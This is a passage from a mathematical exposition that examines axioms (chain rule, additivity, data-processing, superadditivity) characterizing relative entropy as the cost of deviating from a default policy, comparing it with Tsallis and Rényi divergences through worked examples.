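Next, let all the probabilities be fractions: q(x) = m(x)/N and p(x) = l(x)/M, where m(x) and l(x) are whole numbers. Multiplying N and every m(x) by the same number changes nothing, so we can make each m(x) at least as large as l(x). Give option x a share of m(x) out of N equally likely tickets. The agent keeps l(x) of them, which leaves M equally likely tickets in total. This narrowing costs k log(N/M). By the chain rule, it also costs C(p, q) for choosing an option, plus the average cost of choosing among that option's tickets:

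k log(N/M) = C(p, q) + k Σ p(x) log( m(x)/l(x) ).

Since p(x)/q(x) = N l(x) / ( M m(x) ), rearranging gives

C(p, q) = k Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ).

For example, let q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Suppose the three options start with 15, 9 and 6 of 30 tickets, and we keep 2, 3 and 5 of them. With k = 1, the cost of going from 30 tickets to 10 is log 3 = 1.099. The average cost of choosing among an option's tickets is 0.824. The difference, 0.275, is the relative entropy.

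Finally, fractions can approximate any probabilities as closely as we like, so continuity extends the formula to all policies.

The ticket equation has the same form as the search decomposition in the previous section, but here the chain rule supplies the weights.

The fifth assumption, monotonicity, only fixes the sign of k, since continuity already makes L a multiple of the logarithm. Even monotonicity almost follows if costs can't be negative, because narrowing N options to K by way of M then costs at least as much as narrowing M to K. Gottwald and Braun use this argument to derive the part of the assumption that concerns N.

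Hobson saw relative entropy's behavior under staging as a reason to prefer it to Shannon's entropy, which depends on only one distribution. Hobson and Cheng (1973), in *A Comparison of the Shannon and Kullback Information Measures*, argue that relative entropy has more reasonable additivity properties and, unlike entropy, gives a consistent theory for continuous options and non-uniform priors. Both cases matter for a deviation cost, since few habits give every option the same probability.

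### Weaker assumptions

In *A short characterization of relative entropy*, Leinster (2017) derives the same formula without assuming monotonicity. He keeps the chain rule, symmetry and zero cost for following the default, but replaces continuity with measurability in the default policy alone, which excludes only extremely irregular functions. His result allows k to be negative, which would reward deviation, so obtaining a cost requires the further assumption that k is not negative.

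His proof does not use tickets. As before, L(r) = −k log r, but now for every r between 0 and 1. Suppose p gives every option positive probability, and choose a positive number a small enough that a p(x) ≤ q(x) for every option x. Split each option x into an accepted part, with default probability a p(x), and a rejected part, with default probability q(x) − a p(x). Let the agent always end up in an accepted part, choosing the accepted part of option x with probability p(x).

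We can work out the cost of this policy in two ways. If the agent chooses between accepted and rejected first, it pays L(a), and then nothing, because the default among the accepted parts is already p. If it chooses the option first, it pays C(p, q), and then L( a p(x)/q(x) ) to land in the accepted part. The two totals must agree:

−k log a = C(p, q) − k Σ p(x) log( a p(x)/q(x) ).

The terms in log a cancel, which leaves C(p, q) = k D(p‖q). (If p drops some options, the agent first pays L of the default probability that survives, and the argument applies to the rest.)

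This is a new use of rejection sampling, in which a p(x)/q(x) is the probability of accepting option x and 1/a is the expected number of draws. The chain rule thus takes the log of the total search and subtracts the part that takes place within an option.

Leinster credits the idea of splitting the options to Baez and Fritz's *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy* (2014). They work with pairs consisting of a measurement, which reports only an option's category, and a hypothesis, which gives the probabilities of the options within each category. *On a 2-relative entropy* (2021) explains that the cost compares the actual distribution with the one rebuilt from the category probabilities and the hypothesis.

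Baez and Fritz in effect break the chain rule into two assumptions. The first is that costs add when one measurement follows another. The second is that the cost of a random mixture of situations is the average of their costs, weighted by probability. They also require the cost to be zero when the hypothesis is right. They need only lower semicontinuity rather than continuity, so the cost of a limiting case can be lower than the costs of the cases approaching it, but not higher. Someone who doubts the chain rule can therefore ask whether the adding or the averaging is wrong.

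Leinster shows that the theorem fails without the condition that following the default has zero cost. The quantity Σ p(x) log( 1/q(x) ) meets all his other conditions, but under it the agent in the example would incur a cost of 1.030 for following its default. This cost is also linear in p, so an agent maximizing expected utility minus the cost would have no reason to randomize. At β = 1, the agent in the example would always pick the third option.

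### The effort of controlling a choice

Mattsson and Weibull brought Hobson's theorem into economics with their 2002 paper *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality*, which models the effort of avoiding mistakes. Their axioms describe the disutility of that effort.

Gottwald and Braun report that Mattsson and Weibull build on Hobson's characterization and argue for two of its conditions. The disutility should be monotonic on uniform distributions, and it should not change when someone splits the choice into stages. The first condition is easy to accept in the case of typing, where hitting one key out of ten takes more control than hitting one out of five. The second implies that aiming for the left half of the keyboard, and then for a key within it, takes the same effort as aiming for the key directly.

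The resulting disutility is relative entropy, which gives the logit model when the default is uniform. Economists more often derive that model by adding random terms to the utilities and letting the agent choose the option with the highest total. The two derivations give the same choice probabilities but different achieved utilities. Mattsson and Weibull point out that their approach normalizes achieved utility for the number of alternatives. Under the random-utility approach, ten options each worth u have a combined value of u + β log 10, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the number of options, because the agent gets the best of ten random terms. When the disutility is relative entropy from a uniform default, their combined value is u.

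### What the weights decide

In the chain rule, the cost of choosing within a category is weighted by P_i, the probability that the agent chooses that category. If the weight is instead Q_i, the category's default probability, the cost is reversed relative entropy, D(q‖p). This follows from exchanging p and q throughout Hobson's theorem, provided that the agent never reduces an option's probability to zero. If the weight is P_i^α Q_i^(1−α), with α different from 1, the cost is Tsallis relative entropy of order α.

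The table applies each rule to the running example, with the second and third options in one category as before.

| Cost | Choosing the category | Choosing within it | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.223 | 0.121 | 0.821 | 0.323 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.266 | 0.123 | 0.500 | 0.327 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.641 | 0.159 |
| Tsallis, order 2 (chi-squared) | 0.412 | 0.249 | 1.348 | 0.748 |

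If we weight the stages using each cost's own weights, the total equals the cost of making the decision in one step. So the general idea that stages shouldn't matter doesn't favor any of these costs. The case for relative entropy depends on the specific claim that the weight should be p.

*On uniqueness theorems for Tsallis entropy and Tsallis relative entropy* proves the Tsallis result from continuity, symmetry and the modified chain rule, by the same route through equally likely options and fractions. Leinster needs neither continuity nor the full rule. Let S(p, q) = Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α), and consider two unrelated decisions, one from Q to P and one from q to p. Making them in one order costs C(P, Q) + S(P, Q) C(p, q). Making them in the other order costs C(p, q) + S(p, q) C(P, Q). Symmetry makes these equal, so

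( S(P, Q) − 1 ) C(p, q) = ( S(p, q) − 1 ) C(P, Q).

If we fix one decision for which S isn't 1, the equation implies that the cost of every other decision is proportional to S − 1, which is Tsallis relative entropy up to a factor. This argument fails at α = 1, because S is always 1 and the equation becomes 0 = 0. The theorem for relative entropy therefore requires some form of regularity that the theorem for the other orders doesn't.

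Furuichi changes the rule further by also rescaling the cost of choosing the category. This gives a two-parameter family of costs, each a weighted average of two Tsallis relative entropies.

Which weight is right depends on what the cost stands for. If it stands for deliberation that the agent does as it goes along, the agent compares fish dishes only once it has decided on fish, so the expected cost has weights p, like the expected utility. Weights q could describe an agent that prepares in advance for each category, in proportion to how often its habits would take it there. At order 2 the weight is P_i times P_i/Q_i, so the agent incurs the cost when it reaches a category, and the cost grows with how far the agent has raised that category's probability. It's hard to see why comparing two fish dishes should cost more because the diner rarely orders fish.

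Measures of biological diversity raise a similar question about how much weight to give rare species. *Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) treats the order of such a measure, which sets that weight, as a viewpoint that scientists may choose to suit their purpose. A deviation cost leaves less room for choice because it is supposed to describe something the agent actually gives up.

Even if the cost is incurred as the decision unfolds, weighting by p is justified only if the agent cares about the average cost. An agent with a deadline may mind one very long deliberation more than several short ones, and if it does, the probability-weighted mean isn't the right summary.

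### Costs built from small transfers

Gottwald and Braun try to do without the chain rule. They allow any cost that rises as deliberation shifts probability from less likely tickets to more likely ones. They call the smallest such shift an elementary computation. Welfare economists call the reverse step a Pigou–Dalton transfer, in which a richer person gives some income to a poorer one.

The ordering behind this requirement, relative majorization, places one policy farther from the default than another only if it is farther under every f-divergence. Nothing so far singles out relative entropy, but the policies it produces, the exponential tilts, move farther from the default under every admissible cost as β falls. The tilts for successively smaller values of β can therefore serve as stages of a single deliberation that the agent could stop at any time.

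To single out relative entropy, they look at what happens when the agent splits a decision. They prove, with Hobson's help, that an admissible, continuous cost that obeys the chain rule must be a multiple of relative entropy. They also claim that all f-divergences are superadditive:

C(p, q) ≥ C(P, Q) + Σ P_i C(p_i, q_i).

If this were true, splitting a decision into stages could save effort but never add to it. Gottwald and Braun suggest that relative entropy could then be seen as the minimum contained in every cost, because no better strategy can reduce it.

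The claim is false. Squared Hellinger distance, Σ( √p(x) − √q(x) )², is an f-divergence, and it equals Tsallis relative entropy of order 1/2. Narrowing four equally likely options to one in a single step has a cost of 2(1 − √(1/4)) = 1. Halving the options twice has a cost of 2(1 − √(1/2)) = 0.586 each time, or 1.17 in total, so splitting the decision into stages increases its cost.

The main text of the version that Gottwald and Braun published in the journal *Entropy* makes the claim for every continuous, strictly convex f with f(1) = 0, which includes squared Hellinger distance. The propositions in the preprint's appendix also require f to be differentiable on the whole interval from 0 to 1. That condition excludes squared Hellinger distance, whose slope is infinite at zero, but it doesn't save the claim. Chi-squared divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)², which is differentiable everywhere. Take

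q = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and p = (0.1, 0, 0.9).

The one-step cost is 0.66. If we group the first two options into one category, choosing the category costs 0.64. Choosing within it, from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), costs 1, and the agent makes this second choice with probability 0.1. The staged cost is therefore 0.64 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.74.

The proof has an error near its beginning. For costs of the form Σ f(p(x)), it replaces f(t) with f(t) − c(t − 1) so that the slope at 1 becomes zero. This adds c(N − 1) to the cost of a decision with N options, because the sum of p(x) − 1 over those options is 1 − N. Gottwald and Braun state that the cost is unchanged because probabilities sum to one. The added constants don't cancel in the inequality, because it compares decisions with different numbers of options. If the agent merges two options with a combined probability of u, the one-step side increases by c(1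 − u) more than the staged side. For positive c, proving the inequality for the new function therefore doesn't prove it for the old one.

The extension to non-uniform defaults has a separate gap. If the default is spread over n equally likely tickets, the cost becomes the sum of f(nt)/n over the tickets, where t is a ticket's probability. The earlier proposition requires the function being summed to be zero at t = 1, but its value there is f(n)/n, which is 8.1 for chi-squared divergence with ten tickets. The function also depends on n, which differs between the whole decision and its parts.

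### When staging saves and when it costs

The Tsallis weights show what is true instead. The staged cost with weights p exceeds the one-step cost by

Σ P_i [ 1 − (P_i/Q_i)^(α−1) ] T_α(p_i‖q_i).

For orders above 1, staging lowers the divergence contributed by categories that the agent has made more likely and raises it for those that the agent has made less likely. For orders below 1, the effects are reversed. In the chi-squared example, the category's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.1, so the formula gives an increase of 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08, which matches the rise from 0.66 to 0.74 under staging.

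Relative entropy isn't a lower bound on the other costs either. Gottwald and Braun set the cost of choosing one option out of two to 1, which puts relative entropy in bits. In these units, choosing one option out of 1,024 has a relative entropy of 10 but a squared Hellinger cost of only 3.31. Chi-squared divergence can also be lower than relative entropy: ruling out one of three equally likely options has a chi-squared cost of 0.5 and a relative entropy of 0.585. Rescaling fixes this for chi-squared, which is never less than relative entropy in nats. No rescaling can fix it for squared Hellinger distance, because that distance never exceeds 2 before rescaling and relative entropy has no upper limit. Gottwald and Braun leave open which costs can be written as a positive multiple of relative entropy plus a non-negative term.

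Relative entropy does have a special place when the agent works by elimination. Suppose four categories contain equally many items, all equally likely, and the agent narrows its choice to one category. It can do so at once, by halving twice, or by discarding a tiny fraction of the items at a time:

| Cost | One step | Two halvings | Many tiny steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 3 | 2 | 1.386 |
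| Relative entropy | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | 1.172 | 1.386 |

Discarding a small fraction ε of what remains costs about ε under every Tsallis relative entropy, and these small costs add up to log 4 = 1.386. An agent with a chi-squared cost could therefore lower its total cost by deciding gradually, and the total would approach the relative entropy as the steps became smaller. An agent with a squared Hellinger cost would have a lower total cost if it decided in one step.

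### Do real stages leave the cost unchanged?

The chain rule is most convincing when the stages are only a way of describing the choice. If the agent actually proceeds in stages, its costs can rise or fall, and Gottwald and Braun's example of search shows by how much. Finding one item among 1,024 by checking them one at a time takes about 512 checks on average. If the items are on 32 labeled shelves of 32, finding the shelf and then the item takes about 33. Repeatedly halving a sorted list takes 10 comparisons, which equals the relative entropy in bits but doesn't include the work of sorting the list.

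Stages can also add work. A fixed-length binary label for one of 25 dishes needs 5 bits. Choosing one of five kinds of dish and then one of five dishes of that kind needs two 3-bit labels, or 6 bits in total. The relative entropy of picking a single dish, measured against a uniform default, is 4.64 bits in both cases. Any fixed work at each stage, such as turning a page or recalling what a category contains, also makes the staged choice take more work.

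Relative entropy can be defended as describing an ideal in which stages add no overhead and no benefit, but that ideal also requires the same price of deviation at every stage. Gottwald and Braun allow the price to differ between stages. The agent then uses each category's value, net of deliberation costs, as the utility of choosing that category. In the running example, suppose the price is 1 for choosing a category and 0.5 for choosing within it. If the second and third options share a category, the best policy is (0.163, 0.141, 0.696). If the first and second share one, it is (0.092, 0.407, 0.501). Regrouping the options almost triples the probability of the second, even though the options, utilities and default are unchanged.

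This makes the chain rule partly testable. An experimenter could present the same options in different groupings while keeping the participants' habits the same. If the choice frequencies change, a cost equal to relative entropy times a single constant can't describe how those participants choose.

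## Adding up the costs of independent decisions

The chain rule covers every way of dividing a decision into stages, including those where the second choice depends on the first. A weaker requirement, additivity, concerns only choices that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a diner picks a dish and also a route home. If both the default policy and the chosen policy treat the two choices as independent, the cost of the pair should be the sum of the separate costs:

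C(p₁ × p₂, q₁ × q₂) = C(p₁, q₁) + C(p₂, q₂).

Here p₁ × p₂ is the policy that picks the dish according to p₁ and, independently, the route according to p₂. The chain rule implies additivity because the cost of choosing the route is then the same for every dish.

If two independent decisions have chi-squared costs C₁ and C₂, the pair costs C₁ + C₂ + C₁C₂, so chi-squared divergence isn't additive. The running example costs 0.748, and two independent copies cost 2.054, whereas adding their costs would give 1.495. The first decision in effect multiplies the cost of deviating in the second by 1.748. A diner who ordered something out of character would become more reluctant to try a new route, and a modeler could not predict the route without knowing what else the diner was deciding.

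Fixed costs violate additivity as well as the chain rule. With a fixed cost, two decisions made in one sitting cost less than the same two made in separate sittings.

### Rényi divergences are additive too

For independent decisions, the sum inside the Rényi divergence splits into two factors:

Σ (p₁p₂)^α (q₁q₂)^(1−α) = ( Σ p₁^α q₁^(1−α) ) ( Σ p₂^α q₂^(1−α) ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives

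R_α(p₁ × p₂ ‖ q₁ × q₂) = R_α(p₁‖q₁) + R_α(p₂‖q₂).

At infinite order, the largest ratio for the pair is the product of the two largest ratios, so the logarithms again add. Relative entropy is therefore not the only divergence that adds across independent decisions.

Some additive costs aren't Rényi divergences. One is the variance of log(p/q) under p, which is zero at the default and additive because the variances of independent quantities add. For the default (0.01, 0.99) and the policy (0.99, 0.01), this variance is 0.836. Suppose a waiter swaps the two dishes 9.2% of the time, whichever policy the diner uses. The default becomes (0.1, 0.9), the policy becomes (0.9, 0.1), and the variance rises to 1.738. The swaps make the two distributions more alike, yet the cost more than doubles. The data-processing inequality excludes such costs by requiring that merging or randomly relabelling options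 in the same way under p and q never raises the cost.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, prove that additivity and the data-processing inequality together leave only Rényi divergences and their weighted combinations. Under a mild finiteness condition, explained below, there are non-negative weights m₀ and m₁ on the orders from 1/2 to infinity such that

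C(p, q) = ∫ R_α(p‖q) dm₀(α) + ∫ R_α(q‖p) dm₁(α).

Relative entropy puts all its weight on order 1 in the first integral. The average of relative entropy and the Rényi divergence of infinite order also qualifies, and equals 0.648 in the running example. This average could describe an agent whose cost depends partly on the length of a message and partly on the logarithm of the number of draws in a search.

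The integrals can start at 1/2 because each divergence of order between 0 and 1/2 is a multiple of one of order above 1/2 with p and q swapped. Van Erven and Harremoës show that R_α(p‖q) equals α/(1−α) times R_(1−α)(q‖p) for orders between 0 and 1. For example, the divergence of order 1/4 in one direction is a third of the divergence of order 3/4 in the other. Mu and colleagues don't need to assume anything about the formula for the cost, as earlier characterizations did, including Alfréd Rényi's from 1961.

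### How the proof works

An observer who sees which option the agent took can try to tell whether the agent used p or q. Work by the statistician David Blackwell gives a way to compare such tests. One pair (p, q) is more informative than another if some random relabelling of the options turns the first pair into the second.

Mu and colleagues state the data-processing inequality for deterministic relabelling, but additivity extends it to random relabelling. If the agent also receives an independent random number with the same distribution under p and q, the total cost does not change. A random relabelling of the options is a deterministic function of the option and this number, so the inequality for deterministic relabelling applies to it.

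This ordering leaves many pairs unranked. In one example from the paper, the first decision has a continuum of options s between 0 and 1, with a uniform default and a policy of density 1/2 + s. The second has two options, with a default of (0.5, 0.5) and a policy of (0.63, 0.37). If the policy and the default are equally likely beforehand, the observer can guess which one is in use 56.25% of the time in the first case and 56.5% in the second, so the first pair is not more informative than the second. But the first pair has the higher relative entropy, 0.043 against 0.034, and the higher Rényi divergence at every positive order and in both directions.

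The paper's central theorem links these two comparisons. Except in borderline cases where the extreme values of p/q tie, one pair has higher Rényi divergences than the other at every order exactly when enough independent copies of it are more informative than the same number of copies of the other. With many copies, the comparison depends on the probability that the average of log(p/q) is far from its mean. The Rényi divergences of all orders determine how fast that probability shrinks as the number of copies grows.

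Let pⁿ stand for n independent choices by p. If (p, q) has higher Rényi divergences than (r, s), then for large n

n C(p, q) = C(pⁿ, qⁿ) ≥ C(rⁿ, sⁿ) = n C(r, s).

Dividing by n shows that C(p, q) is at least C(r, s). The cost therefore depends on a pair only through its Rényi divergences, and it never falls when they all rise. Additivity makes this dependence linear, because the Rényi divergences also add when decisions combine. By the Riesz representation theorem, this linear dependence can be written as a pair of weighted integrals.

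### The boundedness condition

A pair is bounded if p/q always lies between 1/M and M for some number M. With finitely many options, this means that the policy gives every option the default allows some probability, however small. The theorem requires the cost to be finite on all bounded pairs. This rules out a cost that is zero at the default and infinite everywhere else, which is additive and obeys the data-processing inequality but which no finite weights can produce.

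The formula also applies only to bounded pairs, so it doesn't fully determine the cost of policies that rule out options. The Rényi divergence of order zero is minus the log of the total default probability of the options that p keeps. It has both required properties, as van Erven and Harremoës show, and is zero for every bounded pair. Adding it to relative entropy leaves the cost unchanged when the agent keeps all its options, but doubles the cost of the policy (0.625, 0.375, 0) from 0.223 to 0.446. Requiring the cost to be continuous in p removes this ambiguity.

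### Why the logarithm is forced

*All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows which step produces the logarithm. Suppose a cost depends on p and q only through the sum S = Σ p^α q^(1−α), for a fixed α between 0 and 1, as the Rényi and Tsallis divergences of order α do. When independent decisions are combined, their values of S multiply and their costs must add, so the function φ that turns S into a cost satisfies φ(st) = φ(s) + φ(t). The same equation makes utility a logarithm of probability in Ortega and Braun's axioms. The data-processing inequality rules out the irregular solutions, leaving φ(S) = −c log S.

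For orders between 0 and 1, −log S can also be interpreted in terms of sampling. If we make N draws, half from p and half from q, the probability that both samples contain the options in exactly the same proportions falls roughly as exp(−N C), where C = −log Σ √(p(x) q(x)), which is half the Rényi divergence of order 1/2. In the running example C is 0.083, so with 100 draws the exponential factor is about 1 in 4,000.

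The same reasoning covers comparisons of more than two distributions, such as a policy, a weekday habit and a weekend habit. The basic term for distributions π₁, …, π_W is

−log Σ π₁(x)^α₁ ⋯ π_W(x)^α_W, with exponents that add up to one.

If an additive comparison obeys the data-processing inequality and is finite on bounded sets of distributions, it is a weighted integral of rescaled terms of this kind and their limits. The limits include the relative entropies between pairs of distributions. Balsubramani credits this theorem to earlier work and focuses on what the terms mean.

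Comparing distributions two at a time can miss part of the difference among them. For example, three distributions on three options might each give probability 0.9 to a different option and 0.05 to each of the other two. The three-way term with equal exponents is then 0.934, while no two-way term exceeds 0.746.

Balsubramani also proves that the weights are unique, apart from a choice of scale for some of the limiting terms. Relative entropy, the Rényi divergence of order 1, therefore cannot be written as a mixture of Rényi divergences of other orders. The same is true of every other order, so these two axioms give no reason to prefer order 1.

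### Decisions that might not arise

We can narrow the family by considering a decision that might never come up. Suppose the agent faces the decision only if the restaurant is open, which has probability ε and is outside the agent's influence. If the agent cares about its average cost, the decision should cost ε C(p, q).

Every f-divergence behaves this way. When the restaurant is closed, p and q agree, so that case contributes f(1) = 0, and the remaining terms are multiplied by ε. Rényi divergences take a logarithm after summing, so they don't behave this way, except for relative entropy in either direction.

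To see how this narrows the family, let the agent face n independent copies of a decision with probability 1/n and no decision otherwise. By additivity the n copies cost n C(p, q), and multiplying by 1/n brings the cost back to C(p, q), whatever n is. Here are the actual values for the running example:

| Copies, n | Rényi, order 1/2 | Relative entropy | Rényi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.323 | 0.558 |
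| 10 | 0.116 | 0.323 | 3.314 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.323 | 51.224 |

As n grows, Rényi divergences of orders above 1 increase without limit, and those of orders below 1 shrink to zero. In the integral formula no term is negative and the total must stay at C(p, q), so the orders above 1 must have zero weight. The orders below 1 contribute nothing in the limit, which leaves

C(p, q) = a D(p‖q) + b D(q‖p), with a and b non-negative.

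An additive f-divergence must therefore be a positive combination of relative entropy and its reverse. Additivity doesn't rule out the reverse because the decision is equally likely to arise under p and q, so weighting by p or by q gives the same result. In the chain rule, that choice of weighting distinguishes relative entropy from its reverse.

If the agent can rule out an option at a finite cost, b must be zero. Suppose p rules out an option that the default q allows, and let p_ε be the policy that follows p with probability 1 − ε and q otherwise. We can produce p_ε from p by replacing the chosen option, with probability ε, with a fresh draw from q. Applying the same replacement to q leaves it unchanged, so by the data-processing inequality p_ε costs no more than p. But D(q‖p_ε) grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the cost of p would be infinite if b were positive.

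### The cost of running an experiment

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *The Cost of Information*, use the same kind of linearity in an economic theory of learning. They consider an experiment that produces results with different probabilities in different states of the world, and they ask what it costs to run. They have four axioms:

1. Equally informative experiments cost the same.
2. The cost of two independent experiments is the sum of their costs.
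3. An experiment that succeeds with probability ε, and otherwise reveals nothing, costs ε times as much as one that always succeeds.
4. The cost varies continuously with the distribution of the log-likelihood ratios and with their moments.

The second axiom makes a survey of 100 customers ten times as expensive as a survey of 10. Together the axioms force the cost to be

C = Σ β_ij D(μ_i‖μ_j),

where μ_i is the distribution of results in state i, and the non-negative coefficient β_ij reflects how hard it is to tell state i from state j when i is true. If there are only two states, and we read them as "the agent deliberated" and "the agent followed its default", this is the formula with a and b above. Pomatto and colleagues don't assume the data-processing inequality, which follows from their formula.

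They defend the third axiom by arguing that at any other price the experimenter could get the same result for less. If the unreliable experiment cost more than ε times the full price, the experimenter could save money by tossing a biased coin and running the reliable one with probability ε. If it cost less, the experimenter could repeat it until it succeeded, which takes an expected 1/ε attempts, and pay less than the full price on average. A similar argument works for deliberation if the agent can randomize for free, can tell when an attempt has failed, and cares only about average cost.

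Pomatto and colleagues discuss earlier work by Ebanks, Sahoo and Sander, who derived a similar formula by assuming that the cost is additive and that it is a sum of separate terms, one for each result. Pomatto and colleagues see no obvious economic meaning in the second assumption. With f-divergences, which also have a separate term for each option, one consequence of this structure does have a clear meaning, because it makes the cost proportional to the chance that the decision arises.

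Pomatto and colleagues let the coefficients β_ij and β_ji differ to model the difference between refuting a claim and confirming it. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no single observation confirms it. The direction of relative entropy creates a similar asymmetry for an agent. Raising an option's probability from 0.01% to 1% gives a relative entropy of 0.036, while lowering it from 1% to 0.01% gives 0.009. Reversing the direction swaps these numbers.

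Additivity also depends on which distributions the relative entropy compares. Economists often measure the cost of information by mutual information, which is the average relative entropy of an agent's beliefs after an experiment with respect to its beliefs before. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Pomatto and colleagues calculate that, under mutual information, observing infinitely many flips costs only about 3.6 times as much as observing one, because later flips mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed. Under the cost measure they propose, each flip adds the same amount.

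### Correlating unrelated choices

Additivity fixes the cost of a pair of choices only when the agent makes them independently. An agent whose default choices are independent could still correlate them, for instance by taking the scenic route only after ordering fish. Superadditivity requires that correlating independent choices never saves cost:

C(p, q₁ × q₂) ≥ C(p₁, q₁) + C(p₂, q₂),

where p is the joint policy, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it gives to each choice taken alone. Relative entropy satisfies this because

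D(p ‖ q₁ × q₂) = D(p₁‖q₁) + D(p₂‖q₂) + D(p ‖ p₁ × p₂).

The last term is the mutual information between the two choices, which is zero only when they are independent.

Suppose the diner chooses between two dishes and two routes, with a uniform default over the four combinations. Deliberation raises the probabilities of the better dish and the better route to 0.75 each. If the choices are independent, the four combinations have probabilities (0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.0625), where the first has both better options and the last has neither. The policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) also picks each better option with probability 0.75, but never picks both worse options. The policy (0.58, 0.17, 0.17, 0.08) keeps the same two probabilities at 0.75, but picks both better options or both worse options more often than independent choices would.

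| Cost (nats) | Independent | Never both worse | Matching more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.262 | 0.347 | 0.266 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.288 | infinite | 0.267 |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.139 | 0.317 | 0.135 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.446 | 0.405 | 0.472 |

Avoiding the worst combination raises relative entropy from 0.377 to 0.5 bits but lowers the Rényi cost of order 2, so an agent with the Rényi cost would prefer avoiding that combination to choosing independently. If the utilities of the dish and the route add, expected utility is the same under all three policies, and the agent would link two unrelated choices only to reduce its cost.

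Every Rényi order other than 1 creates such an incentive. Start from the independent policy and move a small probability δ from each mixed combination, one to the combination with both better options and one to the combination with neither. The sum inside the Rényi divergence changes by about

δ α ( 1.5^(α−1) − 0.5^(α−1) )²,

because p/q is 1.5 for each better option and 0.5 for each worse one. The change is positive unless α = 1. For orders above 1 it raises the cost, so the agent saves by moving probability the other way. For orders below 1 it lowers the cost, and the agent gains by making its choices match. At infinite order, avoiding the worst combination lowers the cost from log 2.25 to log 2.

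In *Lectures on Entropy. Part I*, Jakšić (2018) proves that relative entropy is, up to a positive factor, the only cost that meets four conditions. The cost must be continuous, satisfy the data-processing inequality, be superadditive, and equal the sum of the separate costs exactly when the choices are independent. Unlike the linearity argument, this theorem excludes reversed relative entropy without a separate assumption.

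The proof again uses many copies of a decision, but allows small errors. Suppose D(p‖q) is larger than D(r‖s). By Stein's lemma, an observer of N copies of the first decision can almost always recognize p and will mistake q for p with a probability of only about exp(−N D(p‖q)). Jakšić uses this test to generate N new choices. If the agent used q, these are exactly N independent draws from s, and if it used p, they are approximately N independent draws from r.

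The data-processing inequality implies that the generated choices have a total cost of at most N C(p, q). Superadditivity implies that this total is at least the sum of the individual costs, each of which is close to C(r, s) by continuity. Without superadditivity, even slight correlations between the choices could make the total much lower when there are many of them. So C(p, q) is at least C(r, s), and the cost therefore ranks decisions as relative entropy does. Comparing different numbers of copies then shows that the cost is proportional to relative entropy.

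Mu and colleagues require the conversion to reproduce the second set of copies exactly, so very rare outcomes matter, and so do the Rényi divergences of every order. Jakšić can ignore outcomes whose total probability tends to zero, so relative entropy alone determines whether the conversion is possible.

Superadditivity is plausible if coordinating two choices takes extra work, such as remembering the dish when choosing the route. But an agent that draws a dish and a route together, then accepts or rejects the pair, can save effort by correlating the choices. The independent policy then takes 2.25 draws on average, while the policy that never picks both worse options takes 2.

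## Relabelling, merging and duplicating options

Some axioms concern two descriptions of a single decision, whereas additivity relates a pair of decisions to its parts. If a restaurant renumbers its menu or lists the same dish twice, the diner's habits and intentions stay the same, and the effort of acting against habit seems to stay the same too. Each kind of redescription gives a requirement on the cost, and some of these requirements rule out many more divergences than others.

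### Names, units and copies

The cost should stay the same when we permute the options' names in the same way under p and q. Every f-divergence and every Rényi divergence meets this requirement, because each treats all options alike. The requirement excludes costs that depend on how close the options are to each other. For example, a pianist whose hand rests on one key can reach the next key more easily than a key two octaves away. We could model this with a cost that weights the probability moved by the distance it moves, but that cost changes if we swap the names of a near key and a far one.

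We can also relabel continuous options by changing the variable or units that describe them. Suppose a driver on a 60 km journey can go at any speed from 30 to 60 km/h, doesn't care which, and has a cost that depends only on the policy's entropy, so the best policy is the most spread out. If we describe the choice by speed, the policy is uniform over speeds and the driver exceeds 45 km/h half the time. If we describe it by journey time, the policy is uniform between one and two hours and the driver exceeds 45 km/h only a third of the time. A cost computed from the average of a function of p/q avoids this problem, because a change of variable multiplies both densities by the same factor. The f-divergences and Rényi divergences therefore don't change, but switching from km/h to m/s multiplies the integrated squared difference between the densities by 3.6.

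Duplicates cause a similar problem, which economists illustrate with buses. A commuter chooses between a car, with utility 0, and a red bus, with utility 1. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, which makes no difference to the commuter. If habit splits evenly between car and bus, the default is (0.5, 0.5) before the painting and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) after it. Here is the probability of taking a bus of either color at β = 1:

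| Cost | Red buses only | Red and blue buses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 0.731 | 0.845 |
| Relative entropy from the default | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Squared distance from the default, Σ(p − q)² | 0.750 | 0.833 |

With plain entropy, spreading probability over two colors raises the value of the decision by 0.549. This is more than half the difference in value between car and bus, even though the commuter doesn't care about color. With relative entropy, the value stays at 0.620.

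The last row shows that measuring the cost from a default is not enough. Under squared distance, a given shift toward the buses has a lower cost when it is split between two options. Relative entropy also needs the right default, because it too gives 0.845 if we reset the default to one third for each option after the painting. The argument for (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) is that paint doesn't change how often the commuter takes a bus out of habit.

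### What the data-processing inequality leaves

The data-processing inequality implies that duplicates don't matter. Painting the buses is a random relabelling, and so is ignoring their color, which undoes the painting. Neither step can raise the cost, so both must leave it unchanged. In *Information Measures*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) call the weaker requirement "sufficiency", which covers only relabellings that lose no information about whether the agent used p or q.

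Now suppose that the cost is separable, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each option:

C(p, q) = Σ δ( p(x), q(x) ).

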